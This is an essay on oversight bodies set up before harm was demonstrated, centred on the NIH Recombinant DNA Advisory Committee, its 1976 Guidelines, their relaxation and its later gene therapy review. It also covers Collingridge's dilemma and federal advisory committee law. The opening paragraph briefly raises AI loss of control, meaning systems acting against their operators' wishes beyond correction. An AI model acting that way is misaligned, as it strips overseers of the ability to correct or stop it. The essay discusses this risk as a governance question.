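# Oversight bodies created before harm was demonstrated: recombinant DNA, planetary protection, biosecurity and nanotechnology

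## What it means to oversee a risk before harm, and how to tell whether it worked

Anticipatory oversight of a technology begins while the feared harm is still hypothetical. Safety and environmental regulation usually starts later, after a product or pollutant has injured people and investigators have traced the injury back to it. A few times, though, the United States government has put someone in charge of a hazard before it had hurt anyone. The main precedents are the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a panel that the National Institutes of Health chartered in 1974 to advise on gene-splicing experiments; NASA's quarantine against lunar microbes and its planetary protection office; the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on life-science research that someone could misuse; and nanotechnology, where existing agencies coordinated with one another without a new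 regulator. Governments now face a similar choice over loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them.

When a government creates an oversight body early and nothing bad happens, it is hard to tell whether the body prevented harm or there was no harm to prevent. If there was none, the body took up researchers' time and money without protecting anyone. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, raises this difficulty about the early recombinant DNA experiments and about the particle colliders that a few experts feared might destroy the Earth. In both cases experts assessed the danger, the research went ahead, and no catastrophe followed. The assessments may have been sound, or they may have been closer to a formality, and humanity took a dangerous step and got lucky. Nuclear power and aviation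 provide better evidence because operators log many small failures and can see whether the safeguards caught them, whereas a new field often has no small failures to count.

### What counts as evidence of a hazard

A feared harm can be speculative, have a plausible mechanism, or be demonstrated. It is speculative when someone has described how it could happen but no observation yet supports the idea, as with the colliders, where other experts thought the disaster remote or impossible. It has a plausible mechanism when a known process or a warning from the laboratory shows how the injury could occur, but no one has yet been injured. It is demonstrated when injury or damage has occurred and investigators have traced it to the technology.

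Tracing harm to its cause can take a long time. In *Settling into the midstream?*, a study of nanotechnology governance, Bosso (2016) recalls that the benefits of DDT and other synthetic pesticides were obvious at once, while their ill effects took decades to detect, measure and acknowledge. Harm may therefore already be occurring when an oversight body starts work, even if no one has yet demonstrated it.

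Evidence of a mechanism is also weak in a political fight. Defenders of a technology can weigh existing jobs and products against a risk that is "essentially theoretical", as US nanotechnology officials did in 2010. Bosso finds the same argument in the debates over pesticides in 1947 and 1972 and over recombinant DNA and industrial chemicals in the 1970s, and grants that it is reasonable on its face. But until someone is hurt, the argument applies equally well to real and imaginary hazards.

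### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of why oversight is hard to time. He argued that early on, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

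To control a harmful technology, people must know that it does or will do harm and, at the same time, be able to change it, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Collingridge's example was the car, whose design and use were easy to change in 1908, when it was impossible to foresee smog or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but change had become very hard. Technologies grow dependent on one another, so changing one means changing many, and the people who profit from them organise to keep them.

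Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected easily. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later scholars often quote the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work, including practical advice such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

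Croy makes a good objection that the remedy also requires some ability to predict. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring for it either. Croy answers that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that developers should keep some correctable options among those they pursue. This seems right, and it applies directly to early oversight. A body with only speculation to go on has little basis for choosing one rule over another, whereas a plausible mechanism of harm at least indicates where to put the barrier.

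The dilemma is also less severe in practice than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as separate conditions that vary by case. A new machine may pollute in a familiar way, so regulators understand the risk before they understand the machine. Scientific research is unusual in that knowledge of its extreme risks can be very poor while control is strong. Governments pay for much of the work, review proposals, and can declare a moratorium, and the researchers tend to know one another. Most of these means of control are gone once a technology has left the laboratory and millions of people use it.

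Writers on AI have taken up the same problem. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) applies Collingridge's dilemma to the question of when to act in the global governance of AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) links the dilemma to the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. It cites scholarship reporting that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

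### Anticipatory governance

Scholars of science policy have a broader idea with a similar name. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2013) defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies while that is still possible. The capacity has three parts. Foresight means thinking through several possible futures without betting on one of them. Engagement brings in the public, and integration puts social scientists to work alongside scientists and engineers. The paper presents anticipatory governance as a contribution to steering technology toward humane ends, and acknowledges that it may not be a complete solution. Others use the phrase more loosely. An essay published by Foresight for Development uses it to mean little more than foresight combined with practical action.

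A government can pay for a great deal of foresight and public discussion across society without making any person or body responsible for the hazard. In *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development*, Roco, Harthorn and colleagues list instruments that can operate when too little is known for a full risk assessment, such as voluntary codes, surveys of public attitudes and observatories. They also report that voluntary reporting schemes for nanomaterials had limited impact.

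### What an early body can do

Designation is a formal decision that a named body is responsible for a given risk. It does not determine how much the body can do about that risk, which can range from very little to a great deal.

A coordinating body gets agencies to share information and plan together, while each agency keeps its own powers. An advisory body makes recommendations to an official, who decides. A funding condition has more force because it binds anyone who takes government money, and the agency enforces it by withdrawing the money. A company that pays for its own research can ignore such a condition, although, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, public agencies' decisions do much to persuade private researchers to follow. A binding rule applies to everyone in the jurisdiction, whether or not they have a grant, and carries penalties. A veto lets its holder stop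 a particular experiment, launch or product before it goes ahead.

This ranking is rough, since a veto over one space mission may matter less than a funding condition that covers a whole science. Powers also combine. A committee that can only advise may still shape an entire field if it advises the agency that awards the grants and the agency usually follows its advice. The committee loses that influence if the agency stops doing so.

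### How federal advisory committees work

Influence that depends on someone else's authority matters here because the American government so often responds to a new concern by creating a federal advisory committee, a panel made up mostly of outside experts. Under *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the U.S. Code chapter that now contains the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, these committees only give advice, and the President or a federal officer decides what to do about it, unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise.

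The Act also regulates how the committee operates. The committee cannot meet until a charter is on file stating its purpose, duties, expected cost and the official to whom it reports. Its membership must be fairly balanced in points of view. The public may attend meetings, with some exceptions, and read the minutes. A designated federal employee must call or approve every meeting, so a committee that notices a new danger cannot convene on its own to discuss it. The employee must also attend each meeting, may adjourn it, and approves the agenda except where the committee advises the President.

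The Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees. A coordinating group of agency officials therefore does not have to hold open meetings or publish minutes, which makes it easier to run and harder for outsiders to judge.

Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 federal advisory committees in the 2023 fiscal year, 58% of them required by statute. None could compel the government to act on a report. When a committee that advises the President makes public recommendations, the President must tell Congress what the administration will do about them, or why it will do nothing. There is no similar requirement for other committees' recommendations.

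A committee normally expires after two years unless the President or the agency renews it, though Congress can set a different term for those it creates. A 1993 presidential order required agencies to end a third of the committees that existed at the agencies' discretion. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* reports that the administration eliminated about 160 committees in 2025, the most in nearly three decades of records; the average since 1997 had been 39 a year. It eliminated almost a third of the 160 against the recommendation of the agencies that oversaw them. Congress had created more than 580 committees, and agencies could not end many of those on their own. NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026) describes a committee on long COVID that the government closed before its first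 meeting. The White House told NPR that the dissolved committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective."

An anticipatory body has difficulty answering that charge. Every two years somebody has to argue for keeping it, and if it has no harm to point to, critics can use that as a reason to close it.

### How little a quiet record proves

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a feared hazard has a 10% chance of being real. If it is real, the chance of harm is 50% under a useless oversight body and 10% under an effective one. If it is not real, no harm occurs under either.

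The probability of seeing no harm is then 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95 under the useless body and 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99 under the effective one. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that the body is effective and then sees no harm. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, that confidence rises only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%, so the observer has learned almost nothing about the body.

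The result depends heavily on how likely the hazard was in the first place:

| Chance that the hazard is real | No harm, useless body | No harm, effective body | Belief that the body is effective, after seeing no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 99% | 51% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 64% |

Waiting longer hardly helps. Suppose an oversight body is equally likely to be perfect or useless, and the hazard has a 10% chance of being real. Even if a real hazard would be certain to strike under a useless body, an unbroken safety record raises the observer's belief that the body works from 50% to at most 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%, because there is a 90% chance that no hazard existed and a useless body would have had the same record.

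Harm is much more informative than its absence. In the original example, the useless body is five times as likely to let harm through, so a single harm cuts the observer's belief in the body from 50% to about 17%, whatever the initial chance that the hazard was real. A body can therefore lose its reputation after one harm and be unable to regain it through decades without another. The absence of harm does lower the chance that the hazard was real, from 10% to about 7%, and people who want to relax the rules can fairly cite that. All of this assumes that observers would notice the harm if it occurred, and the case of DDT shows that they may not.

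### Four questions for each case

If the record alone cannot show whether oversight worked, the evidence has to come from what the body did and the circumstances in which it acted.

The first question is what people knew about the hazard when oversight began. As the table shows, the absence of harm is some evidence that oversight worked if the hazard was nearly certain, but very little if it was speculative. Asking this question also guards against hindsight, since a precaution that later looks excessive may have been sensible at the time.

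A body's charter sets out its formal power, but it often matters more whether anyone with money or legal authority adopted the body's recommendations.

One test of an oversight body is whether it changed what researchers did, for example by leading them to postpone an experiment, build a safer laboratory or drop a project. Such changes leave traces even when no harm ever appears. A body that changed nobody's behaviour can hardly claim credit for the absence of harm. Even where behaviour did change, the body may not have prevented anything, because the abandoned experiment may have been harmless.

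Collingridge's test of correctability can be applied to an oversight body by looking at how it responded to new evidence or a real harm. A body that set its first rules in ignorance will have got some of them wrong. It should be able to loosen them when the danger turns out smaller than people feared and tighten them when somebody gets hurt.

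## The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and laboratory safety, 1974 to the mid-1980s

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In a typical experiment of the 1970s, a biologist used an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that many bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome. The biologist then joined a fragment of foreign DNA to the cut ends and put the enlarged loop back into a bacterium, which copied the fragment every time it divided. Talbot notes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the fragment was usually one gene or less, in a cell that already had thousands, so the experiments did not produce organisms that were half one species and half another. But the fragment could come from almost any species, and the standard host was *Escherichia coli*, many strains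 of which live in the human gut.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

The safety dispute began in 1971 over an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack advised Berg to use a carrier that could not grow in a bacterium that grows in people. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) through most of the dispute, adds that Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed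 the *E. coli* step that autumn.

Biologists had some reassuring evidence about SV40 as a virus, but nobody had data on what its genes might do inside a bacterium that could spread from one person's gut to another's. Millions of people had accidentally received SV40 in the 1950s, in polio vaccine grown in monkey kidney cells. In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to review the tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any of these viruses caused human cancer, or that the vaccine had changed cancer rates, although a fuller study remained to be done.

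Meanwhile the technique was becoming easy. Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, had isolated an enzyme that left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*. When Boyer described this work at a conference in the summer of 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the hazards.

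Some of the feared harms had a plausible mechanism. Bacteria pass resistance genes between species in nature, and this had already spread drug resistance widely, so a laboratory that gave a new resistance to a disease-causing microbe could do harm. The tumour-virus scenario was much more speculative. To harm anyone, the altered bacterium would have had to escape, survive among its competitors or pass its plasmid to a hardier strain, and then somehow get working viral genes into human cells.

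The National Institutes of Health's draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), called the hazards "purely speculative" and suggested that escaped bacteria would die out because foreign DNA would probably slow their growth. By its calculation, a strain that starts as 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its rival falls to one in a million within about 200 generations, or little more than a week for bacteria that divide every hour. The statement acknowledged that this calculation does not cover a foreign gene that helps the bacterium, as antibiotic resistance does wherever people use antibiotics.

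### A committee before a consensus

The Academy asked Berg to lead its committee. In a letter published in July 1974, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One was making plasmids that could give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or a toxin they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

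NIH chartered the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) on 7 October 1974, less than three months after the letter and twenty weeks before the international meeting opened at Asilomar. Popular accounts often say that Asilomar created the RAC. The order matters because NIH gave a named body the job while scientists still disagreed about what the rules should be, and in some cases about whether there should be any. The RAC's original 14 members were all scientists.

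About 150 people attended the Asilomar conference of 24–27 February 1975. Berg chose whom to invite, mostly molecular biologists who worked with recombinant DNA. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file nothing until the conference ended. David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned the opening session that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

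The participants nearly failed to agree. A working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate classification of experiments. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter asking for the pause but now wanted to end it without any such categories. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, thought his own working group's proposals for animal viruses were too weak and wrote a minority report alone. The most productive idea was biological containment, which Sydney Brenner of the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, England, promoted energetically. Scientists would cripple the bacteria and viruses so that they could not survive outside the laboratory, rather than rely only on walls and filters. One group stayed up that night and had designed a safer virus by morning.

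On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one of them suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over the rules. Fredrickson reports that this made the scientists more determined to unite. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next morning a large majority of the participants agreed that work should resume with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, and that some experiments should still wait. Four or five people, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, voted against the statement as a whole.

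The RAC first met in San Francisco on 28 February and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. Some records give the date as 26 February. That cannot be right if, as everyone agrees, the meeting followed the Asilomar conference, which ran until midday on the 27th.

### How the 1976 Guidelines worked

The RAC spent most of 1975 writing permanent rules. Many people wrote to criticize its July draft, most of them because they found it too lax, and a new subcommittee revised it. In December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Fredrickson held a public meeting on the result in February 1976 and sent some questions back to the committee. He released the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they took effect that day for the NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (National Institutes of Health, 1976). The Federal Register, the government's official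 gazette, published them on 7 July, so some sources date them to June and others to July.

Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had co-chaired the 1973 conference and helped to organise Asilomar, explained the reasoning behind the guidelines in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). Because the hazards were conjectural, NIH would start with high levels of containment and lower them only when it had substantial evidence for doing so.

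The Guidelines banned some experiments outright. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms or from certain tumour viruses, clone genes for very powerful toxins such as botulinum, or make a plant disease more virulent. They also could not release a recombinant organism into the environment, or give a microbe a drug resistance it did not acquire naturally if that might compromise a treatment. The Guidelines also limited cultures whose recombinant DNA was known to make harmful products to 10 litres, though the RAC could grant exceptions.

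For everything else, researchers had to combine physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory with open benches. At P2, staff restricted access during experiments and used safety cabinets for work that produced many airborne droplets. A P3 laboratory drew air inwards, and its staff handled open vessels only inside safety cabinets. A P4 laboratory was a sealed facility with airlocks and showers, where scientists worked through gloves attached to airtight cabinets.

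The biological levels applied to *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not normally establish itself in the human bowel. EK1 was K-12 with a suitable plasmid or virus as carrier. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the carrier further and show in laboratory tests that no more than one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the inserted DNA in ordinary surroundings. EK3 required tests in animals as well. EK2 and EK3 systems needed certification from the NIH director, who acted on the RAC's advice. By January 1977 he had certified a handful at EK2, and nobody had yet submitted one for EK3.

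Singer's summary gives the combinations for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher chops up all of an organism's DNA and puts the unsorted fragments into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals; birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants with no known disease or toxin | P2 with EK1 |
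| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The rules were stricter for DNA from species more closely related to humans, because that DNA was more likely to contain viruses that infect people or genes that would work in a human body.

Suppose a university biologist in 1977 wanted to find a particular chicken gene. The biologist would not know which DNA fragment contained it and so would need a shotgun experiment, which required a P3 laboratory and an EK2 strain from the certified list. In the grant application, the biologist would have to estimate the hazard and describe the precautions. A university committee, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committee, would check that the laboratory met the standard. The NIH panel that judged the application's scientific merit would also judge whether the hazard estimate was correct, and it could refer a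 disagreement to the RAC.

The biologist could qualify for less strict containment by learning more about the DNA. Purifying the chicken fragment to 99% and showing that it held no harmful genes, before starting the experiment, lowered the requirement by one step, either to P2 with EK2 or to P3 with EK1. After a shotgun experiment, a researcher who had isolated the bacteria with the right gene and shown that they carried nothing harmful could continue at P2 with EK1. This arrangement was sensible because it gave researchers a reason to produce the safety information that the RAC lacked.

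### Grant money as the only sanction

NIH had no regulatory power. It issued the Guidelines under its general authority to support research and made them a condition of its grants and contracts, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), a record of hearings, includes a talk in which Singer called this "a powerful sanction not a trivial one". She reported that researchers had destroyed material they had made under the Asilomar recommendations because the new Guidelines prohibited it. Singer had helped design the system and was hardly neutral, but researchers' willingness to destroy their own work suggests that they took the Guidelines seriously.

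The condition applied to most recombinant DNA research because the federal government funded most of it. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Department of Defense and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the Guidelines to their own grantees. An interagency committee later got its member agencies to require compliance from all federally funded researchers, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

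Companies that paid for their own research were outside the system. Singer wanted enforceable rules for them too, but thought NIH was the wrong agency to enforce them because it was a major sponsor of the research. In January 1980 NIH formally added a voluntary scheme, under which a company could register its biosafety committee and submit experiments for review. Talbot counted 51 companies that had registered committees by 1983. Several of them asked permission to exceed 10 litres to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and the RAC recommended approval after studying each proposal.

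The National Institutes of Health (NIH) saw an advantage in having no statute. It argued in the draft impact statement that a law would cover everyone but would be slow to pass and hard to change, while the containment rules would "surely require timely revision". The director could change a grant condition by signing a new version, but he still had to persuade people that the change was safe. The 1976 Guidelines called for annual review but set out no procedure for making changes.

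The system also depended on laboratories to report their own breaches. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the RAC had recommended but the NIH director had not yet certified. After discovering the problem, they destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically inferior and less safe. They announced their success at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that autumn that the scientists had admitted the violation and that others in the field were asking how the group had worked so much faster than a Harvard team.

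NIH's leaders said they learned of the breach only because a reporter from the journal *Science* called them, and a senator questioned them about the delay. Nobody was hurt, and the problem seems to have been more with the paperwork than with the plasmid's safety. But a dangerous experiment could have gone unreported in the same way. NIH later showed that it would cut a researcher's grants, after it investigated an unauthorised gene therapy experiment from 1980.

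### Cambridge and Congress

On the day Fredrickson released the Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing on whether to allow the research at all. Harvard planned to build a containment laboratory inside an old biology building with an insect problem. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an article by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who opposed the work. The moratorium lasted longer than three months, and The Economist's *One city's concern* put the total delay to research at Harvard and MIT at seven months.

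The council also asked for a review board. Some people wanted it to include supporters and opponents of the research and a few neutral citizens, but the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected this. The board instead consisted of a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nurse, a doctor, an engineer, a social worker, a community worker and a professor of urban policy. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 more hours. In January 1977 they decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

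The Cambridge City Council made almost all of the board's recommendations law in February. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported at the time that Mayor Alfred Vellucci had proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance. The ordinance made modest additions, requiring a written manual of procedures and safety training for all laboratory staff. The National Library of Medicine notes that laboratory technicians also gained representation on the institutional committees. Unlike the Guidelines, the ordinance had the force of law within the city. Princeton, Berkeley, several other towns, New York State and Maryland also made the NIH rules mandatory.

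In 1977 the federal interagency committee recommended a law to extend the Guidelines to private industry, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year. More than 100 witnesses appeared before four subcommittees. But the sponsors could not agree on what a law should contain, and no bill reached the floor of either house. The Guidelines therefore remained a condition of funding and never became a general rule.

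By October 1978 federal officials were relaxing their requirements, but Cambridge's ordinance stayed the same, a problem the rest of the country avoided. Harvard's $600,000 laboratory was almost ready to open, and the Harvard Crimson's *Send in the Clones* (1978) reported that it might have more safety features than the new federal rules required. This gives some support to NIH's view that statutes are slow to change. However, the ordinance does not seem to have driven research away. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, credits the debate with leading to the city's later biotechnology boom, though that probably overstates the effect of one ordinance.

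### How the evidence loosened the rules

In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess *E. coli* K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. Two British scientists had already presented some of the evidence at Asilomar, in experiments suggesting that K-12 seldom passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid working group had made similar calculations, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to think this evidence through.

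NIH also supported experiments that tested the original fear. Researchers used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect humans. It was a good stand-in because they could put the genes of a real tumour virus into the *E. coli* system and then expose the virus's normal host. In 1979 Chan and colleagues reported that they had inserted polyoma DNA into lambda, a virus that grows in *E. coli*, and given the recombinant virus and its DNA to mice and to mouse cells in culture.

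Preparations containing one copy of the polyoma genome never caused an infection. Others contained two copies joined together, a harder test because a cell might recover an intact genome from the pair. The two-copy preparations were at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma itself when injected into mice. Neither kind caused an infection by mouth, the route of exposure for a laboratory worker who swallowed bacteria.

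These results are strong evidence against the scenario that had worried Pollack in 1971. People had feared that cloning the genes would give the tumour virus a new way to spread, but it made the virus far less infectious. The experiments covered only one virus in one family of hosts, and had no bearing on toxins or antibiotic resistance.

The experiment also exposed a fault in the Guidelines, which made it hard to find out whether their restrictions were necessary. Under the 1976 rules, cloning the DNA of an animal virus required either a P4 laboratory or an EK3 strain. There were very few P4 laboratories and no EK3 strains. Fredrickson acknowledges in the preface to his memoir that the restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

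The restricted research itself also provided reassurance. Biologists using recombinant DNA found that animal and plant genes often contain interruptions, which a cell must edit out before it can make the protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so an animal gene inserted into them at random was unlikely to work.

NIH took eighteen months after Falmouth to issue new Guidelines. The RAC had begun drafting revisions in the spring of 1977, and NIH published them for comment that September. After another public meeting and workshops on animal viruses and plant diseases, NIH published a second, 136-page proposal in July 1978 and mailed it to more than 2,500 people. The final version, released on 22 December 1978, lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least worrying kinds.

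They also expanded the RAC to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Each local committee had to include two people from outside the institution. The Guidelines also gained a procedure for amendment. Anyone could propose a change, which NIH published at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee discussed the proposal in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision.

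After that the rules changed about every three months. NIH exempted more experiments, lowered more containment levels and dropped many requirements for prior approval. In 1980 and 1981 some people, including several of the scientists who had organised Asilomar, wanted to abolish the RAC and make the remaining Guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept the RAC and the Guidelines but continued to relax the rules. By about 1982 local committees handled most of the remaining oversight, and the RAC was about to take up human gene therapy.

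The absence of accidents after 1978 is more informative than the absence before, which strict containment might have explained. NIH then removed many of the barriers and the number of laboratories grew into the thousands, but Talbot still reported in 1983 that nobody had demonstrated a hazard. This suggests that most of the feared danger never existed, although the inference does not cover the experiments that NIH continued to restrict.

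### Prudence, a false alarm or scientists protecting their own

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, regard the first Guidelines as a success and credit researchers who were willing to pause exciting work and talk openly with other disciplines, the press and the public. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, reaches a similar conclusion in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and that the caution delayed the science by two or three years at most, though this figure is an informed guess by someone who was involved.

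Some critics considered the danger imaginary and thought even two years of precautions was too long. Watson was making this argument by 1975. Universities built expensive laboratories, and scientists waited for certified strains. Singer herself told Congress that the rules had slowed the work, but she thought the delay was useful because it gave people time to evaluate the results.

The usual defence, that hindsight is unfair, seems right for the decisions of 1974 to 1976. A few experts could see a route to serious harm, nobody could estimate how likely it was, and waiting did relatively little harm. The defence is much weaker for 1978, when the rules still stood even though specialists had agreed that K-12 was harmless. In early 1979 Singer complained that the RAC had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Walters mainly blames the lack of an amendment procedure, which made any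 proposal to relax the rules look like an attempt to break them. He adds that pressure from Congress and the health secretary may have slowed things further. On this account, NIH was right to create the committee early but should have given it a quick way to revise the rules.

Critics on the other side thought scientists had kept the decision for themselves. At Asilomar, Science for the People circulated an open letter in which several molecular biologists argued that their profession could not regulate this work wisely on its own and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference. The critics also objected that the scientists had defined risk as laboratory safety and left out all other concerns, including what people might eventually do with the power to alter genes.

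Fredrickson, who was sympathetic to the scientists, describes their belief in a right to govern their own research as the central theme of the controversy. When Joseph Califano, the health secretary, ordered NIH to add more non-scientists to the RAC, Berg and others protested that laymen would not understand the issues, according to the National Library of Medicine. The Cambridge board had already given them reason to think that laymen could.

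Singer answered the charge of narrowness by agreeing that people should discuss the ethics of future applications, but in a wider forum than a committee on laboratory practice. She also thought that scientists could take responsibility for applying knowledge only once they had it. Her first point is persuasive because experiments could answer the RAC's narrow question, but no test on mice could settle whether anyone should alter human heredity. Her second point faces Collingridge's dilemma, since the applications may be much harder to control by the time the knowledge exists.

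The two criticisms also weaken each other. If the scientists had only wanted to protect themselves, it would be hard to explain why they banned some of their own experiments and why NIH then made the rules stricter than Asilomar had. It is also hard to see why a group of citizens with no stake in the research would spend months on the question and ask for slightly more rules if the rules were a pointless burden. Many scientists probably believed in the strict safety rules and also accepted them partly to keep legislators out. The Cambridge verdict is the best available evidence that their judgement of the risk was not merely self-serving, although the board took up the safety question much as NIH had framed it.

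The narrow definition left out deliberate misuse. The National Institutes of Health gave it one paragraph in the draft impact statement, calling the problem hypothetical and quoting a government lawyer's opinion that the treaty against biological weapons already covered it. The federal government had no advisory board dedicated to the misuse of life-science research until 2004.

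## The same committee and human gene therapy, 1980 to 2026

The RAC never faced a demonstrated harm in laboratory safety. Its second job, reviewing experiments that put genes into patients, is a harder test of the committee because a patient died. Gene therapy tries to treat a disease by adding or altering genes in a patient's cells. Researchers often deliver the gene with a vector, usually a disabled virus, because viruses are good at getting their DNA into cells.

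Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the first attempt at human gene therapy in 1980. He treated two patients with beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Italy and one in Israel. He took out some of their bone marrow, exposed it to recombinant DNA carrying a gene for part of haemoglobin, and put it back. His university's committee on human experiments had not approved this. Neither patient seems to have been helped or harmed.

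According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), officials later censured Cline for misleading regulators and barred him from NIH funding. Other accounts describe a milder penalty, in which he lost several grants and had to accept close supervision of his later work. Either way, the funding condition applied to an American scientist working in foreign hospitals, where a domestic statute might not have. But NIH could only punish him afterwards, and nobody had been in a position to stop the experiments.

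### Reviewing each trial in public

In 1982 *Splicing Life*, a report by a presidential commission on medical ethics, proposed changes to the oversight of genetic engineering. The RAC formed a working group on gene therapy in 1984 to respond to the report, and a year later the group published *Points to Consider*, a list of questions that researchers would have to answer before a trial. The questions covered the choice of disease, the results in animals, the selection of patients and what they would be told. The RAC also refused to consider any genetic change that patients could pass on to their children.

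The RAC therefore had a procedure five years before the first approved treatment. It first used the procedure in 1988, on a study that put a marker gene into patients' cells to trace the cells rather than to treat disease. According to the Institute of Medicine, the committee's approval of the study was controversial because the investigators had been reluctant to give reviewers the safety information they wanted. In 1990, in the first approved trial of gene therapy, researchers treated a child with severe combined immunodeficiency, an inherited failure of the immune system.

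A research team first took its plan to two committees at its own institution. The institutional biosafety committee considered whether the vector might spread, and the institutional review board, which oversees research on people, considered consent and the risk to the volunteers. The RAC then questioned the researchers at a public meeting and voted, and the NIH director made the final decision. Patients, reporters and rival scientists could attend the meeting, so a team planning a similar trial could learn what had worried the reviewers.

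The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the same trials. It had decided in 1984 to regulate gene therapy products, and its authority came from statutes, so it covered companies that took no federal money. A sponsor had to submit its plans to the FDA before treating anyone, and the agency could put a trial on hold. But the law protects companies' commercial secrets, so the FDA worked largely in private and often could not tell other researchers why it had stopped a trial. The RAC could discuss dangers openly, but its only leverage was grant money.

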